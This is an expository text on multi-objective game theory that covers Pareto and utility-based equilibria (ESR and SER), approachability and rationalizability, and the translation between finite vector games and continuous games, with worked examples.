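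The game with Top and Bottom shows one reason for doubt. It has many equilibria because player 1 does not rank (1, 0) against (0, 1). Player 2's mistakes do not affect player 1's payoffs, so they give player 1 no reason to prefer one row to the other. Player 2's best reply depends only on whether player 1 chooses Top more than half the time. Every equilibrium on the path is therefore perfect.

### Comparing strategies by their worst outcomes

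As Hamel and Löhne object, players may leave a Pareto equilibrium for a payoff that is unranked against it. Consider a zero-sum game in which the vectors are the row player's losses and the column player's gains:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Bottom** | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Every payoff vector in this game has the form (a, −a), and no two different vectors of this form can be compared. Every pair of strategies, pure or mixed, is therefore a Pareto equilibrium, so the concept does not narrow down which strategies the players will choose.

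Hamel and Löhne's test compares strategies by all the losses the opponent could inflict. A strategy is *minimal* for the row player if no other strategy is better by this test. If the row player chooses Bottom with probability b, the possible losses run from (b, −b) to (−b, b) and always include (0, 0). Top leads only to (0, 0), so it is better than any strategy with b above zero and is the only minimal strategy.

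The column player compares possible gains in the same way. A coin toss between Left and Right always gives (0, 0). With any other strategy, the column player might get (0, 0) or gain one good and lose the other. The coin toss is therefore the only *maximal* strategy, the column player's counterpart of a minimal one. The comparison reduces the square of equilibria to a single pair of strategies.

It does not always narrow the prediction, however. Consider again the earlier game from Hamel and Löhne in which Bottom and Right form a Pareto equilibrium:

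| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| **Bottom** | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

If the row player chooses Top with probability p, the expected loss is (3 − 3p, 1 − p) against Left and (1 + 3p, 3 + p) against Right.

- When p is at least ⅓, the loss against Right is at least as large in both components. Both components rise with p, so p = ⅓ is better than any higher value. It limits the row player's expected losses to (2, 3⅓).
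- When p is below ⅓, raising p lowers the largest possible loss of the first good, 3 − 3p, but raises the largest possible loss of the second, 3 + p. No value of p from 0 to ⅓ is therefore better than another.

The minimal strategies are those with p at most ⅓. A similar calculation shows that the column player's maximal strategies choose Left with probability q at most ½. The pairs of these strategies form a rectangle. The Pareto equilibria lie on only two of its edges, where p = 0 or q = ½, and exclude the corner where p = ⅓ and q = ½. The comparison therefore leaves more pairs of strategies than Pareto equilibrium does. Its advantage is that each player can choose from their own list without anticipating the other's choice, and knows the worst that can happen.

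Hamel and Löhne also combine the two ideas by requiring a Pareto equilibrium in which the row player's strategy is minimal and the column player's is maximal. They prove that every finite zero-sum vector game has one. The proof starts with an equilibrium, with value t, of the game in which both players weight all the goods equally. The row player's strategy keeps the total loss at or below t, and the column player's keeps it at or above t. If the row player's strategy is not minimal, or the column player's is not maximal, that player can replace it with one that is and that leads to no worse outcomes. Both limits still hold, so the total is exactly t. Neither player can then improve one component without worsening another, since doing so would move the total beyond the other player's limit.

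A minimal strategy does not have to be part of any Pareto equilibrium. In another of their examples, the row player has a third option:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (0, 0) | (3, −3) |
| **Middle** | (−3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| **Bottom** | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Whatever the column player does, some mixture of Top and Middle gives an expected loss of (0, 0), so Bottom is never an efficient reply. But the row player does not know the column player's strategy, and so does not know which mixture to use. Any strategy other than Bottom risks an expected loss of more than one unit of at least one good. Bottom is therefore minimal, and it suits a row player who must not lose more than one unit of either good.

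### Guarantees over repeated play

If the players repeat this last game many times, the row player can do much better than Bottom. The row player chooses Top until the column player chooses Right, which gives the row player a loss of (3, −3). The row player then chooses Middle until the column player chooses Left, which cancels that loss, and then returns to Top. The total loss is always either (0, 0) or (3, −3), so after T rounds the average loss of the first good is at most 3/T, and the average loss of the second is never positive.

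Blackwell called a set of payoff vectors *approachable* for a player if some strategy for the repeated game makes the player's average payoff vector converge to the set with probability 1, whatever the opponent does. Here the row player can approach the set of loss vectors with no positive component, although no strategy guarantees such a loss in a single round.

In a finite game, a closed convex set is approachable exactly when, for every mixed strategy of the opponent, the player has a mixed reply whose expected payoff vector lies in the set. The player does not need to know the opponent's strategy. Whenever the average payoff vector is outside the set, the player finds the nearest point of the set and draws the hyperplane through it that separates the average from the set. By the minimax theorem, some mixed strategy keeps the next round's expected payoff vector on the set's side of this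 hyperplane, whatever the opponent does. Playing that strategy in every such round moves the average towards the set.

Hamel and Löhne describe the approachable set as the earliest attempt to generalise the value of a game to vector payoffs. A player can rely on it only if what matters is the average payoff over many rounds. The set shows what a player can guarantee, but does not predict what two players with their own goals will do.

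### Rationalizable strategies

All the equilibrium concepts above assume that players correctly anticipate one another's strategies. Rationalizability, as Kokkala and colleagues define it, assumes only that players reject a strategy if a single alternative is better against everything the others might choose, and know that the others reason the same way. It uses no probabilities, because players who cannot rank the outcomes may also have no preferences over lotteries.

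A list of some strategies for each player is *mutually nondominated* if no player would reject any of their own listed strategies when the others might choose any of theirs. Kokkala and colleagues prove that the rationalizable strategies form the largest such list.

This approach never eliminates a pure Pareto equilibrium. If each player lists only their equilibrium strategy, the lists are mutually nondominated, because no alternative dominates that strategy against the others' equilibrium strategies. All these strategies are therefore rationalizable, and the prediction can only stay the same or widen, as it does in the duopoly. Bade studied another duopoly, in which the price is 2 minus total output, the unit cost is 1, and the firms care about profit and sales. Any output from 0 to 1 is rationalizable for each firm, so the prediction includes the pair (1, 1), which is not an equilibrium.

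We can find the rationalizable strategies of a finite game by repeatedly removing the strategies that players would reject. Some strategies always remain in a finite game, but an infinite game may have none left. Suppose two players name whole numbers, the higher number wins, and a player who loses would still rather have named a higher number. Each player rejects 0 because 1 is better whatever the other player names. Once 0 is gone, each rejects 1 in favour of 2, and so on, so every number is eventually rejected. But if a game has a pure Pareto equilibrium, the strategies in that equilibrium are rationalizable, so the existence theorems for pure Pareto equilibria also guarantee that rationalizable strategies exist.

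More information about preferences never adds a rationalizable strategy, because players still reject everything they rejected before, but it can remove many. In one example from Kokkala and colleagues, both players choose from {1, 2, 3}. Player 1 prefers lower numbers if player 2 chooses 1 and higher numbers if player 2 chooses 2. Player 2 always prefers 2 to 3 but cannot compare either with 1. Player 2 therefore rejects only 3, and all of player 1's strategies are rationalizable. If we learn that player 2 always prefers 1 to both 2 and 3, only 1 remains for player 2. Player 1 then also chooses 1, so the only rationalizable profile is (1, 1).

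Suppose both firms in the duopoly value a unit of profit at least as much as α units of revenue. Each firm's rationalizable outputs then run from 2 + α/(1 + α) to 5 − 2α/(1 + α). With α = 1 the range is 2.5 to 4, and with α = 3 it is 2.75 to 3.5. As α grows, the range shrinks towards 3, the output of a firm that cares only about profit.

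## Equilibrium when each player's utility function is known

Predictions narrow as an analyst learns more about how players trade one objective against another. Suppose the analyst knows these trade-offs completely. Each player i then has a known utility function uᵢ that turns every payoff vector into one number, so the player can rank any two vectors. But a mixed strategy leads to several possible vectors, and the player can apply uᵢ either before or after averaging them.

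- *Expected scalarised returns* (ESR) apply the utility function to each outcome and then average: Σₐ uᵢ(pᵢ(a)) · s₁(a₁) · … · sₙ(aₙ).
- *Scalarised expected returns* (SER) average the vectors first and then apply the utility function: uᵢ(pᵢ(s)), where pᵢ(s) is the expected payoff vector.

Röpke and colleagues give the example of a commuter who values speed and comfort, with utility function u = p₁ · p₂. Suppose a trip is equally likely to give (0, 2) or (2, 0). Each outcome has utility 0, so the expected utility (ESR) is 0. The average vector is (1, 1), so the utility of the average (SER) is 1. The two criteria always agree when utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, because taking the sum before or after averaging gives the same result.

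Suppose the commuter makes T independent trips and applies u to the average vector over all of them. That average is (1 + e, 1 − e) for some random error e, so its utility is 1 − e². Since the mean of e² is 1/T, the expected utility is 1 − 1/T. This equals the ESR value of 0 for a single trip, rises to 0.9 for ten trips, and approaches the SER value of 1 as T grows.

### Which criterion fits

ESR suits a player who cares about the result of each play, and SER suits one who plays many times and cares about the average payoffs. Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Study of Nash Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* that one game can include both kinds of player. For example, an employer who offers the same job terms to many applicants may care about the average mix of talents in the team, while each applicant has only one interview and cares about its result.

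In another of their examples, a resident of an apartment block and an athlete share a small gym. The vectors give the benefit to the heart and the gain in strength, with the resident's first:

| | Athlete: cardio | Athlete: lifting |
|---|---|---|
| **Resident: cardio** | (4, 1); (4, 1) | (5, 1); (1, 4) |
| **Resident: lifting** | (1, 4); (5, 1) | (1, 3); (1, 3) |

The resident seldom trains and judges each workout separately. The resident's utility is p₁² + p₂, so cardio is better for the resident whatever the athlete does. The athlete has utility p₁ · p₂ and cares about average payoffs over a long training schedule. Either activity alone gives the athlete a utility of 4, but dividing the time equally gives average payoffs of (2.5, 2.5) and a utility of 6.25. In the only equilibrium, the resident always does cardio and the athlete alternates between the two activities at random. An athlete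 who judged each workout separately would have no reason to prefer this mixture to either activity alone.

As a way of ranking one-off lotteries, SER conflicts with expected utility theory, which assumes that preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. *Independence* means that if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery between A and C is at least as good as the same lottery between B and C. SER can violate this condition. The commuter considers (2, 0) and (0, 2) equally good, since both have utility 0. Combining each with an even chance of (0, 2) turns the first into a coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2), which has utility 1 under SER, but leaves the second as (0, 2) for certain, which has utility 0.

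*Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) studies games between players who satisfy the other three axioms but not independence. Such players may strictly prefer to randomise, and must then be able to commit to the result. For example, a commuter whose coin lands on (0, 2) would want to toss it again. Players with the opposite preference would pay a fee to avoid randomising between two options they like equally.

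The conflict largely disappears if the player repeats the game many times, because the average payoff vector is then almost certain. But SER also assumes that each player uses the same mixed strategy in every round, which excludes strategies that respond to earlier rounds, such as those in Blackwell's theory of approachability.

### ESR leads to an ordinary game

Under ESR, we can replace each payoff vector pᵢ(a) with the number uᵢ(pᵢ(a)). This gives a finite game with one payoff per player, often called the *trade-off game*, whose expected payoffs are the players' ESR. By Nash's theorem, this game has a mixed equilibrium (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020, *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*).

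The utility functions can have any shape, including jumps, for example from 0 to a positive value when profit reaches the level that a lender requires. If the strategy sets are infinite, continuous utility functions turn a continuous vector game into a continuous scalar game, so a mixed equilibrium exists by Glicksberg's theorem.

Under SER, the utility of a mixed strategy is not generally an average of the utilities of its actions, so this reduction does not work.

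### A game with no equilibrium under SER

Rădulescu and colleagues use a game they call the (Im)balancing act to prove that equilibria can fail to exist under SER. Each player chooses left (L), middle (M) or right (R), counted as 1, 0 and −1. If the two choices sum to k, both players receive the vector (2 + k, 2 − k). For example, they receive (4, 0) if both choose L and (2, 2) if both choose M.

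The row player has utility p₁² + p₂² and prefers unequal components. The column player has utility p₁ · p₂ and prefers equal ones.

Let r and c be the average numbers that the row and column players choose under their mixed strategies. The expected vector is (2 + r + c, 2 − r − c), which gives

- the row player a utility of 8 + 2(r + c)²;
- the column player a utility of 4 − (r + c)².

The column player's best replies are the strategies with c = −r, which make the components equal. The row player can then gain by switching to L or R, since at least one of them makes r + c nonzero. So no pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium.

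Apart from a change of scale, this is the earlier game in which one player wants two numbers to be far apart and the other wants them close together. Its mixed equilibrium corresponds here to the row player mixing L and R equally and the column player playing M. These strategies form an equilibrium under ESR, with expected utilities of 10 and 3. Under SER, the row player would gain by switching to L every time, because the mixture gives an average payoff of (2, 2), with utility 8, while L gives (3, 1), with utility 10.

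This problem cannot arise with a single objective and a strictly increasing utility function, because SER then ranks a player's strategies in the same order as expected payoff does.

### When both players dislike mixing

In the (Im)balancing act, only one player dislikes averaging. Röpke and colleagues asked whether an equilibrium must exist if all the players have strictly convex utility functions, and found a counterexample with only two actions each. Player 1 chooses the row, and player 1's vector comes first:

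| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | (2, 0); (1, 0) | (1, 0); (0, 2) |
| **B** | (0, 1); (2, 0) | (0, 2); (0, 1) |

Both players have utility p₁² + p₂². Suppose player 1 chooses A with probability x and player 2 chooses A with probability y. Their expected vectors are

- (x(1 + y), (1 − x)(2 − y)) for player 1;
- (y(2 − x), (1 − y)(1 + x)) for player 2.

Player 1's utility is therefore x²(1 + y)² + (1 − x)²(2 − y)². For every y this is a strictly convex function of x, so it reaches its maximum on [0, 1] only at x = 0 or x = 1. The same is true of player 2's utility as a function of y. Neither player has a mixed best reply, so any equilibrium would have to be pure.

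The utilities of the pure profiles are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
| **B** | 1, 4 | 4, 1 |

In every cell, one player can raise their utility from 1 to 4 by switching actions. From (A, A), player 2 switches to B, then player 1 switches to B, then player 2 returns to A, and finally player 1 returns to A. The game therefore has no equilibrium under SER. Under ESR, each player chooses each action with probability ½ in equilibrium and has an expected utility of 2.5. Under SER, the same strategies give each player an average vector of (0.75, 0.75) and a utility of 1.125, which a player could double by switching to either pure action.

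More generally, a player with a strictly quasi-convex utility function, whose value at any point between two others is below the larger of the values at those two points, mixes actions only if they all give the same expected vector, which is rare. Crawford describes a two-action game in which the row player wins an amount a if both players choose their first action, an amount b if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. If a and b are different positive amounts and at least one player has strictly quasi-convex preferences over lotteries, no equilibrium exists. If a = b, it is an equilibrium for each player to choose both actions equally often, because neither can then change the probabilities of the outcomes. Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, prove that almost all games have no mixed equilibrium when players have convex risk valuations.

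### Quasi-concave utilities guarantee an equilibrium

*Theorem* (Röpke and colleagues). If every player in an MONFG maximises SER and has a continuous quasi-concave utility function, the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

The proof treats each mixed strategy as a point in a continuous strategy set. Player i's set is the simplex of probabilities over their actions, which is compact and convex. The payoff fᵢ(s) = uᵢ(pᵢ(s)) is continuous because uᵢ and pᵢ are.

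It is also quasi-concave in player i's own strategy. Let s and t be two profiles that differ only in that strategy. Expected payoffs are linear in player i's probabilities, so for any λ between 0 and 1,

pᵢ(λs + (1 − λ)t) = λpᵢ(s) + (1 − λ)pᵢ(t).

Because uᵢ is quasi-concave, its value at this vector is at least the smaller of uᵢ(pᵢ(s)) and uᵢ(pᵢ(t)). The Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem then gives a pure equilibrium of the continuous game, which is a mixed equilibrium of the original game.

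The same proof works for continuous vector games, with the set of probability measures Mᵢ in place of the simplex. The utility functions don't have to be increasing, and they need to be quasi-concave only over the vectors the players can reach. For example, p₁ · p₂ is quasi-concave when neither component can be negative.

An equilibrium may also fail to exist if a utility function is discontinuous. Suppose a single player has two actions that pay 0 and 1, and the player's utility from an expected payoff p is p if p < 1 and 0 if p = 1. This utility function is quasi-concave on [0, 1], but the player has no best strategy. If the probability of the second action is below 1, a slightly higher probability is better, and a probability of 1 gives utility 0.

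The mathematics behind the theorem is much older than its use with vector payoffs. Crawford notes that von Neumann's original theorem on zero-sum games needed only quasi-concavity, and that Debreu's result covers other games. Crawford's framework also allows vector outcomes.

Röpke and colleagues defend quasi-concavity as a preference for balanced results over extreme ones, a preference economists often assume consumers have. Experiments on choices between lotteries give quasi-concavity less support. In an experiment by Coombs and Huang, which Crawford cites, 45% of the observations were inconsistent with expected utility. Of these, 59% fitted strictly quasi-concave preferences and 41% strictly quasi-convex ones. But this evidence is about attitudes to risk, so it is more relevant to one-off choices than to the long-run averages for which SER is best suited.

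### Pure equilibria under the two criteria

When nobody randomises, there is nothing to average, so SER and ESR give the same utility. Röpke and colleagues use this fact to compare the pure equilibria under the two criteria.

*Every pure equilibrium under SER is also an equilibrium under ESR.* At such an equilibrium, no player can gain under SER by switching to another action, and that switch changes utility by the same amount under ESR. A mixed deviation cannot help under ESR either, because its utility is an average of its actions' utilities.

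*If all utility functions are quasi-convex, every pure equilibrium under ESR is also an equilibrium under SER.* Quasi-convexity means that the utility of an average of payoff vectors is never higher than the highest utility among those vectors, so a mixed deviation is no better than the best pure one.

Both results assume that each combination of actions leads to one payoff vector with certainty. If a combination could lead to either (0, 2) or (2, 0), the criteria could disagree even when no player randomised.

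Without quasi-convexity, the second result can fail. Rădulescu and colleagues give a game with the same utility functions as in the (Im)balancing act, in which both players again receive the same vector. Each cell shows this vector, followed by the row player's utility and then the column player's:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | (4, 1); 17, 4 | (1, 2); 5, 2 | (2, 1); 5, 2 |
| **M** | (3, 1); 10, 3 | (3, 2); 13, 6 | (1, 2); 5, 2 |
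| **R** | (1, 2); 5, 2 | (2, 1); 5, 2 | (1, 3); 10, 3 |

Only (M, M) is an equilibrium under SER, although they also list (L, L) and (R, R). All three are equilibria under ESR. At (L, L), the column player has a utility of 4 · 1 = 4. Choosing M one time in six would change the average vector to (3.5, 1.17) and raise the utility to about 4.08. At (R, R), choosing M a quarter of the time would raise the column player's utility from 3 to 3.125.

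The two criteria may have no equilibrium in common. In an example from Röpke and colleagues, both players receive (1, 0) if they both choose A, (0, 1) if they choose different actions, and (−10, 0) if they both choose B. Each player's utility from payoffs (p₁, p₂) is 0.1p₁ + max{0, p₁} · max{0, p₂}. Under ESR, A is better than B whatever the other player does, so (A, A) is the only equilibrium. Under SER, (A, A) is not an equilibrium, because the best reply to A is to choose A with probability 11/20, which gives a utility of 0.3025 instead of 0.1. There is an equilibrium under SER in which one player chooses A and the other uses this mixture.

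When utilities are quasi-convex, we can find all the pure equilibria by computing the trade-off game and checking each of its cells. We do not need to know which players maximise ESR and which maximise SER, because the results hold for any mix of the two. Extra objectives add work only when we compute the utilities. Röpke and colleagues (2023) add that a pure equilibrium must exist if the trade-off game is a potential game. For other utility functions, we have to check each candidate against every mixed deviation, which can be a difficult optimisation problem.

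### Equilibrium in beliefs

A player who dislikes mixing can still be unpredictable to the others. Crawford therefore defines an *equilibrium in beliefs*, which does not require players to randomise. In a two-player game, it consists of a belief about each player's action. Each belief must be a probability distribution over strategies that are best replies to the other belief.

In the two-action game with utility p₁² + p₂², suppose each player believes that the other is equally likely to choose A or B. Both actions then give an expected utility of 2.25 under SER, so each player can simply choose one of them, and these beliefs form an equilibrium. In the (Im)balancing act, the column player chooses M and believes that the row player is equally likely to choose L or R.

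Crawford proves that every finite game has an equilibrium in beliefs if preferences are continuous. The proof replaces each player's set of best replies with its convex hull because Kakutani's theorem requires convex sets. If preferences are quasi-concave, the set of best replies is already convex, so every equilibrium in beliefs is a Nash equilibrium.

This solution is hard to reconcile with the main reason for using SER. If the players repeat the game many times and player 1 always chooses A, player 2 will notice and stop believing that B is equally likely. The beliefs are more plausible in a one-off game, but the case for SER is weaker there.

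### Correlated equilibria

In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws an action profile from a known probability distribution and tells each player only their own action. No player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. Under ESR this is the usual concept applied to the trade-off game, so one always exists. Under SER, Rădulescu and colleagues distinguish two versions:

- in a *single-signal* equilibrium, players apply their utility function to the expected vector given the recommendation they have received;
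- in a *multi-signal* equilibrium, they apply it to the expected vector over all the recommendations they might receive.

The (Im)balancing act has no multi-signal equilibrium. Only the overall averages r and c affect utility, so the argument that rules out a Nash equilibrium applies again.

Rădulescu and colleagues propose a single-signal equilibrium in which the mediator recommends (L, M) with probability ¾ and (R, M) with probability ¼. Neither player gains by deviating to a single action, which is the only kind of deviation their definition considers. But the column player, who expects r = ½, gets 3.75 from M and could get 4 by mixing M and R equally. Simulated learners kept following the recommendations, which shows only that they did not find the better mixture. The example works if the mediator recommends the two profiles with equal probability. The column player then expects (2, 2)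 from M, the best possible result, and the row player expects (3, 1) or (1, 3) and cannot do better.

These expectations are hard to reconcile in repeated play. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a single signal as one that stays the same when the players repeat the game. If the row player's recommendation stays the same, the column player's average is (3, 1) or (1, 3), not (2, 2). If the recommendation changes from round to round, the row player's average is (2, 2), and the row player would do better by choosing L every time.

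Rădulescu and colleagues left open whether single-signal equilibria always exist. Crawford's theorem implies that they do for continuous utilities if the mediator can recommend mixed strategies as well as actions. The mediator draws each player's recommendation independently from the best replies in an equilibrium in beliefs. Mixed recommendations are sometimes necessary. For example, a lone commuter choosing between the payoffs (0, 2) and (2, 0) would disobey a recommendation to take either one and would instead mix them. If players can deviate only to single actions, recommending actions is enough, because Kakutani's theorem also applies to the convex hulls of the best single actions.

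In the three-action game above, suppose the mediator recommends (L, L) and (M, M) with equal probability. This is a multi-signal equilibrium, with utilities of 14.5 for the row player and 5.25 for the column player. It is not a single-signal equilibrium if players can mix, because a column player who is told to choose L would rather choose M with probability 1/6. In the multi-signal version, the rounds with (M, M) already provide enough of the second objective, so the column player has no reason to deviate in this way.

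### How utility-based equilibria relate to Pareto equilibria

A utility function is strictly increasing if it rises whenever one component rises and none falls. If every player's utility function is strictly increasing, every SER equilibrium is a Pareto equilibrium of the mixed extension, because a deviation to a dominating expected vector would raise the player's utility. This is a case of the condition from Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues that a scalar payoff must preserve the player's strict preferences. If a utility function is certain to rise only when every component rises, the equilibrium may be only a weak Pareto equilibrium.

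Conversely, by Shapley's theorem, every Pareto equilibrium of a finite game in mixed strategies is an SER equilibrium for some positive weights. The Pareto equilibria of such a game are therefore exactly the profiles that are SER equilibria for some strictly increasing utility functions.

For particular utility functions, however, none of the Pareto equilibria may be an SER equilibrium. In the (Im)balancing act, the two payoff components always add up to 4, so no expected vector dominates another and every profile is a Pareto equilibrium. Yet no profile is an SER equilibrium under the players' actual utility functions.

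ESR equilibria need not be Pareto equilibria of the mixed extension. In the earlier example, a player can choose (4, 0), (0, 4) or (1.5, 1.5). If the utility function is √p₁ + √p₂, the third action has a utility of about 2.45 and the others have 2, so the third is the best choice under ESR. But a coin toss between the first two gives (2, 2) on average, which dominates (1.5, 1.5) and has a utility of about 2.83 under SER.

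### The duopoly with a known utility function

Suppose each firm in the duopoly has the utility function min{profit, revenue/3}. This function is concave and rises when both profit and revenue rise. With Q as total output, firm i's profit is qᵢ(9 − Q) and a third of its revenue is qᵢ(12 − Q)/3. These are equal when Q = 7.5. The firm wants more revenue when Q is below 7.5 and more profit when Q is above it.

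If the rival produces qⱼ, the firm's best reply is

- 7.5 − qⱼ when qⱼ is between 3 and 6, the highest output allowed;
- (12 − qⱼ)/2, the output with the highest revenue, when qⱼ is below 3.

In the first case, producing less would lower revenue and producing more would lower profit. The equilibria are therefore the points with q₁ + q₂ = 7.5 and both outputs between 3 and 4.5. They form a line segment inside the parallelogram of Pareto equilibria. At every equilibrium the price is 4.5 and each firm's profit is 1.5 times its output. Neither firm would gain by randomising under either criterion, because each firm's utility is strictly concave in its own output.

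Knowing the utility functions narrows the prediction from an area to a line, but not to a point, because both firms want the same total output however they divide it within these limits. If firm 2 divides its revenue by 4 instead of 3, its profit and scaled revenue are equal at a total of 8, and the only equilibrium is (3, 4.5).

### Equilibria that are inefficient for the group

A Pareto equilibrium can still be worse for everyone than some other profile. Mannion and Rădulescu (2023), in *Comparing utility-based and Pareto-based solution sets in multi-objective normal form games*, studied how often this happens under SER in a game where both players receive the same vector:

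| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| **R** | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

They compared weighted sums with Cobb–Douglas utilities, which have the form p₁ʷ · p₂¹⁻ʷ, on a grid of strategies and weights. With weighted sums, every pair of weights had at least one equilibrium whose vector no other profile on the grid dominated. With Cobb–Douglas utilities, some pairs had no such equilibrium.

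A direct calculation confirms that this is not just an effect of the grid. Let the row player have w = 1, so that only the first objective matters to that player, and let the column player have w = 0.42. In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses L and the column player chooses L with probability 0.55, which gives both players (2.1, 1.45). If they instead chose L with probabilities 0.8 and 0.62 respectively, both would receive (2.116, 1.456), which is higher in both components. But the row player would then deviate, because choosing L for certain would raise the first component further.

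If the row player cares only about the first objective and the column player only about the second, every profile in which the column player chooses R is an equilibrium. The row player always receives 1 in the first objective, so has no reason to prefer R to L, although R would raise the second objective from 2 to 3. In 100 simulated runs with these preferences, Mannion and Rădulescu found that the learners never settled on (R, R), the only one of these equilibria that is efficient for the group.

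## Translating between finite vector games and continuous scalar games

The existence theorem for quasi-concave utilities under SER relied on turning a finite vector game into a continuous scalar game, in which each mixed strategy becomes a pure strategy. In *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games*, Röpke and colleagues showed that the translation also works in reverse, because every continuous game whose strategy sets are convex subsets of Euclidean space has an equivalent finite vector game.

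### Pure strategy equivalence

Take a continuous game with payoffs vᵢ and an MONFG with payoff vectors pᵢ and known utility functions uᵢ. The two games are *pure strategy equivalent* if they have the same players and each player i has a map φᵢ from strategies in the continuous game to mixed strategies in the MONFG such that

- φᵢ pairs the two sets of strategies one to one and is continuous in both directions;
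- every profile s gives each player the same utility in both games, so that vᵢ(s) = uᵢ(pᵢ(φ(s))), where φ applies each player's map to that player's strategy.

A map that satisfies the first condition is a *homeomorphism*. It can stretch or bend a set but cannot tear it or glue parts of it together.

The construction used for the existence theorem turns every MONFG with continuous utility functions into an equivalent continuous game. It sets vᵢ = uᵢ ∘ pᵢ and takes φᵢ to be the identity map. If the utility functions are also differentiable, we can apply gradient-based methods for continuous games.

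A deviation changes a player's utility by the same amount in both games, so a profile is a pure equilibrium of the continuous game exactly when the matching profile is an SER equilibrium of the vector game. Continuous games often have no pure equilibrium, so it is unsurprising that some vector games have no SER equilibrium.

### The identity game

To go in the other direction, we need a finite game whose expected payoff vector shows exactly which mixed strategies the players are using. Röpke and colleagues call it the *identity game*. With two players and two actions, each payoff vector has four components. The first two show whether player 1 chose A or B, and the last two show the same for player 2. Both players receive the vector in the cell:

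| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| **B** | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

Suppose player 1 uses the mixed strategy (½, ½) and player 2 uses (⅓, ⅔). The action profiles (A, A), (A, B), (B, A) and (B, B) then have probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the expected payoff vector is

1/6 · (1, 0, 1, 0) + 1/3 · (1, 0, 0, 1) + 1/6 · (0, 1, 1, 0) + 1/3 · (0, 1, 0, 1) = (½, ½, ⅓, ⅔).

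This vector is the two mixed strategies written one after the other. The same holds for any number of players and actions. Each component is 1 if a particular player takes a particular action and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of that action.

The utility function does the rest. Given a continuous game and a homeomorphism φᵢ from each strategy set to a simplex, let the vector game have the identity game's payoffs and the utility functions uᵢ = vᵢ ∘ φ⁻¹. Then

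uᵢ(pᵢ(φ(s))) = uᵢ(φ(s)) = vᵢ(s),

so the two games are pure strategy equivalent.

In the profit duopoly, each firm chooses an output from [0, 6]. The translated game gives each firm two actions, interpretable as producing nothing and producing 6 units. An output of q corresponds to choosing the second action with probability q/6, so at the equilibrium (3, 3) each firm chooses each action with probability 1/2. Under SER, each firm's utility is the profit at the average outputs, which is 9. Under ESR, the same strategies give a firm a profit of 0 with probability 1/2 and 18 or −18 with probability 1/4 each, so its average profit is 0. The equivalence therefore holds only for SER.

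### Which strategy sets can be translated

Every compact convex set of dimension k is homeomorphic to the simplex of mixed strategies over k + 1 actions. For an interval, a linear change of scale is enough. For other sets, we can choose a central point in both the set and the simplex, keep directions from the centre the same, and rescale distances so that the boundary maps to the boundary. For example, a point halfway from the centre of a disc to its edge goes to the point halfway from the centre of a triangle to its edge in the same direction.

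This map can take a lot of computation because it requires searching along each ray for the point where the ray leaves the set. Röpke and colleagues suggest using binary search, storing distances for reuse, or training a model to approximate the map.

Convexity is sufficient but not necessary, since a curved arc is not convex but is homeomorphic to an interval. By definition, a continuous game has an equivalent MONFG exactly when each of its strategy sets is homeomorphic to a simplex. This excludes a circle, a ring, two separate intervals and any finite set with more than one point. It also excludes infinite-dimensional sets, such as the set of all mixed strategies on [0, 1].

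For sets that are not convex, Röpke and colleagues propose taking the convex hull and translating the resulting game. An equilibrium of that game may use strategies that the original players do not have, so it needs checking against the original game.

A continuous game can have several equivalent vector games. For example, suppose two players choose s₁ and s₂ from [0, 3] and each receives s₁ + s₂. The identity game represents this game with four objectives and the utility function 3p₂ + 3p₄. A simpler equivalent game uses two objectives, with payoff vectors (0, 0), (0, 3), (3, 0) and (3, 3) and the utility function p₁ + p₂.

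### What the translation changes

The identity game's payoffs depend only on the number of players and the number of actions each has, so every two-player game on intervals gets the same payoff table, whether it describes price competition or pursuit. Everything specific to the game is in the utility functions.

The objectives also lose their usual meaning, since a player has no reason to want a higher probability for its own sake. When a player changes strategy, the probabilities of that player's actions still add up to 1 and the other players' probabilities stay the same, so no deviation can lead to a dominating vector. Every profile of an identity game is therefore a Pareto equilibrium, and the Pareto-based methods of the earlier sections give no information about a game translated this way.

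Röpke (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems*, hopes that algorithms can use the compact matrix format of vector games to solve continuous games. With identity payoffs, the matrix contains no information for an algorithm to use. An algorithm would need a different equivalent game whose payoffs capture some of the original game's structure.

The translation can also destroy quasi-concavity. This does not happen on intervals, because a homeomorphism between intervals is either increasing or decreasing and so preserves quasi-concavity. In two or more dimensions, any homeomorphism we choose destroys the quasi-concavity of some payoffs unless the strategy set is already a simplex.

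To see why, suppose a homeomorphism f preserved quasi-concavity for every payoff. For any closed convex set K, minus the distance to K is a quasi-concave payoff that is highest exactly on K, so the image of K would have to be convex too. Line segments would therefore map to line segments, and corners to corners, where a corner is a point that does not lie inside any segment in the set. But a triangle has three corners, a square has four, and every point on the edge of a disc is a corner, so no such f exists between any two of these shapes. A firm that sets two prices, each within its own range, has a rectangular strategy set, so this problem can arise in simple economic games.

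The theorem by Röpke and colleagues requires the utility function to be quasi-concave over whole payoff vectors. The translated utility function may not meet this requirement, even when the strategy sets are intervals. Suppose player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both from [−1, 1], and player 1 receives xy. This payoff is linear in x, but the identity game's payoff vector contains both players' strategies. The vectors for (−1, −1) and (1, 1) both have utility 1, while the vector halfway between them, for (0, 0), has utility 0. However, the theorem's proof needs quasi-concavity only when one player's strategy changes, and that weaker condition still holds.

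The equilibria of the two games match exactly, but the conditions for existence are often easier to check before translating a continuous game than afterwards.

### Hierarchical strategies

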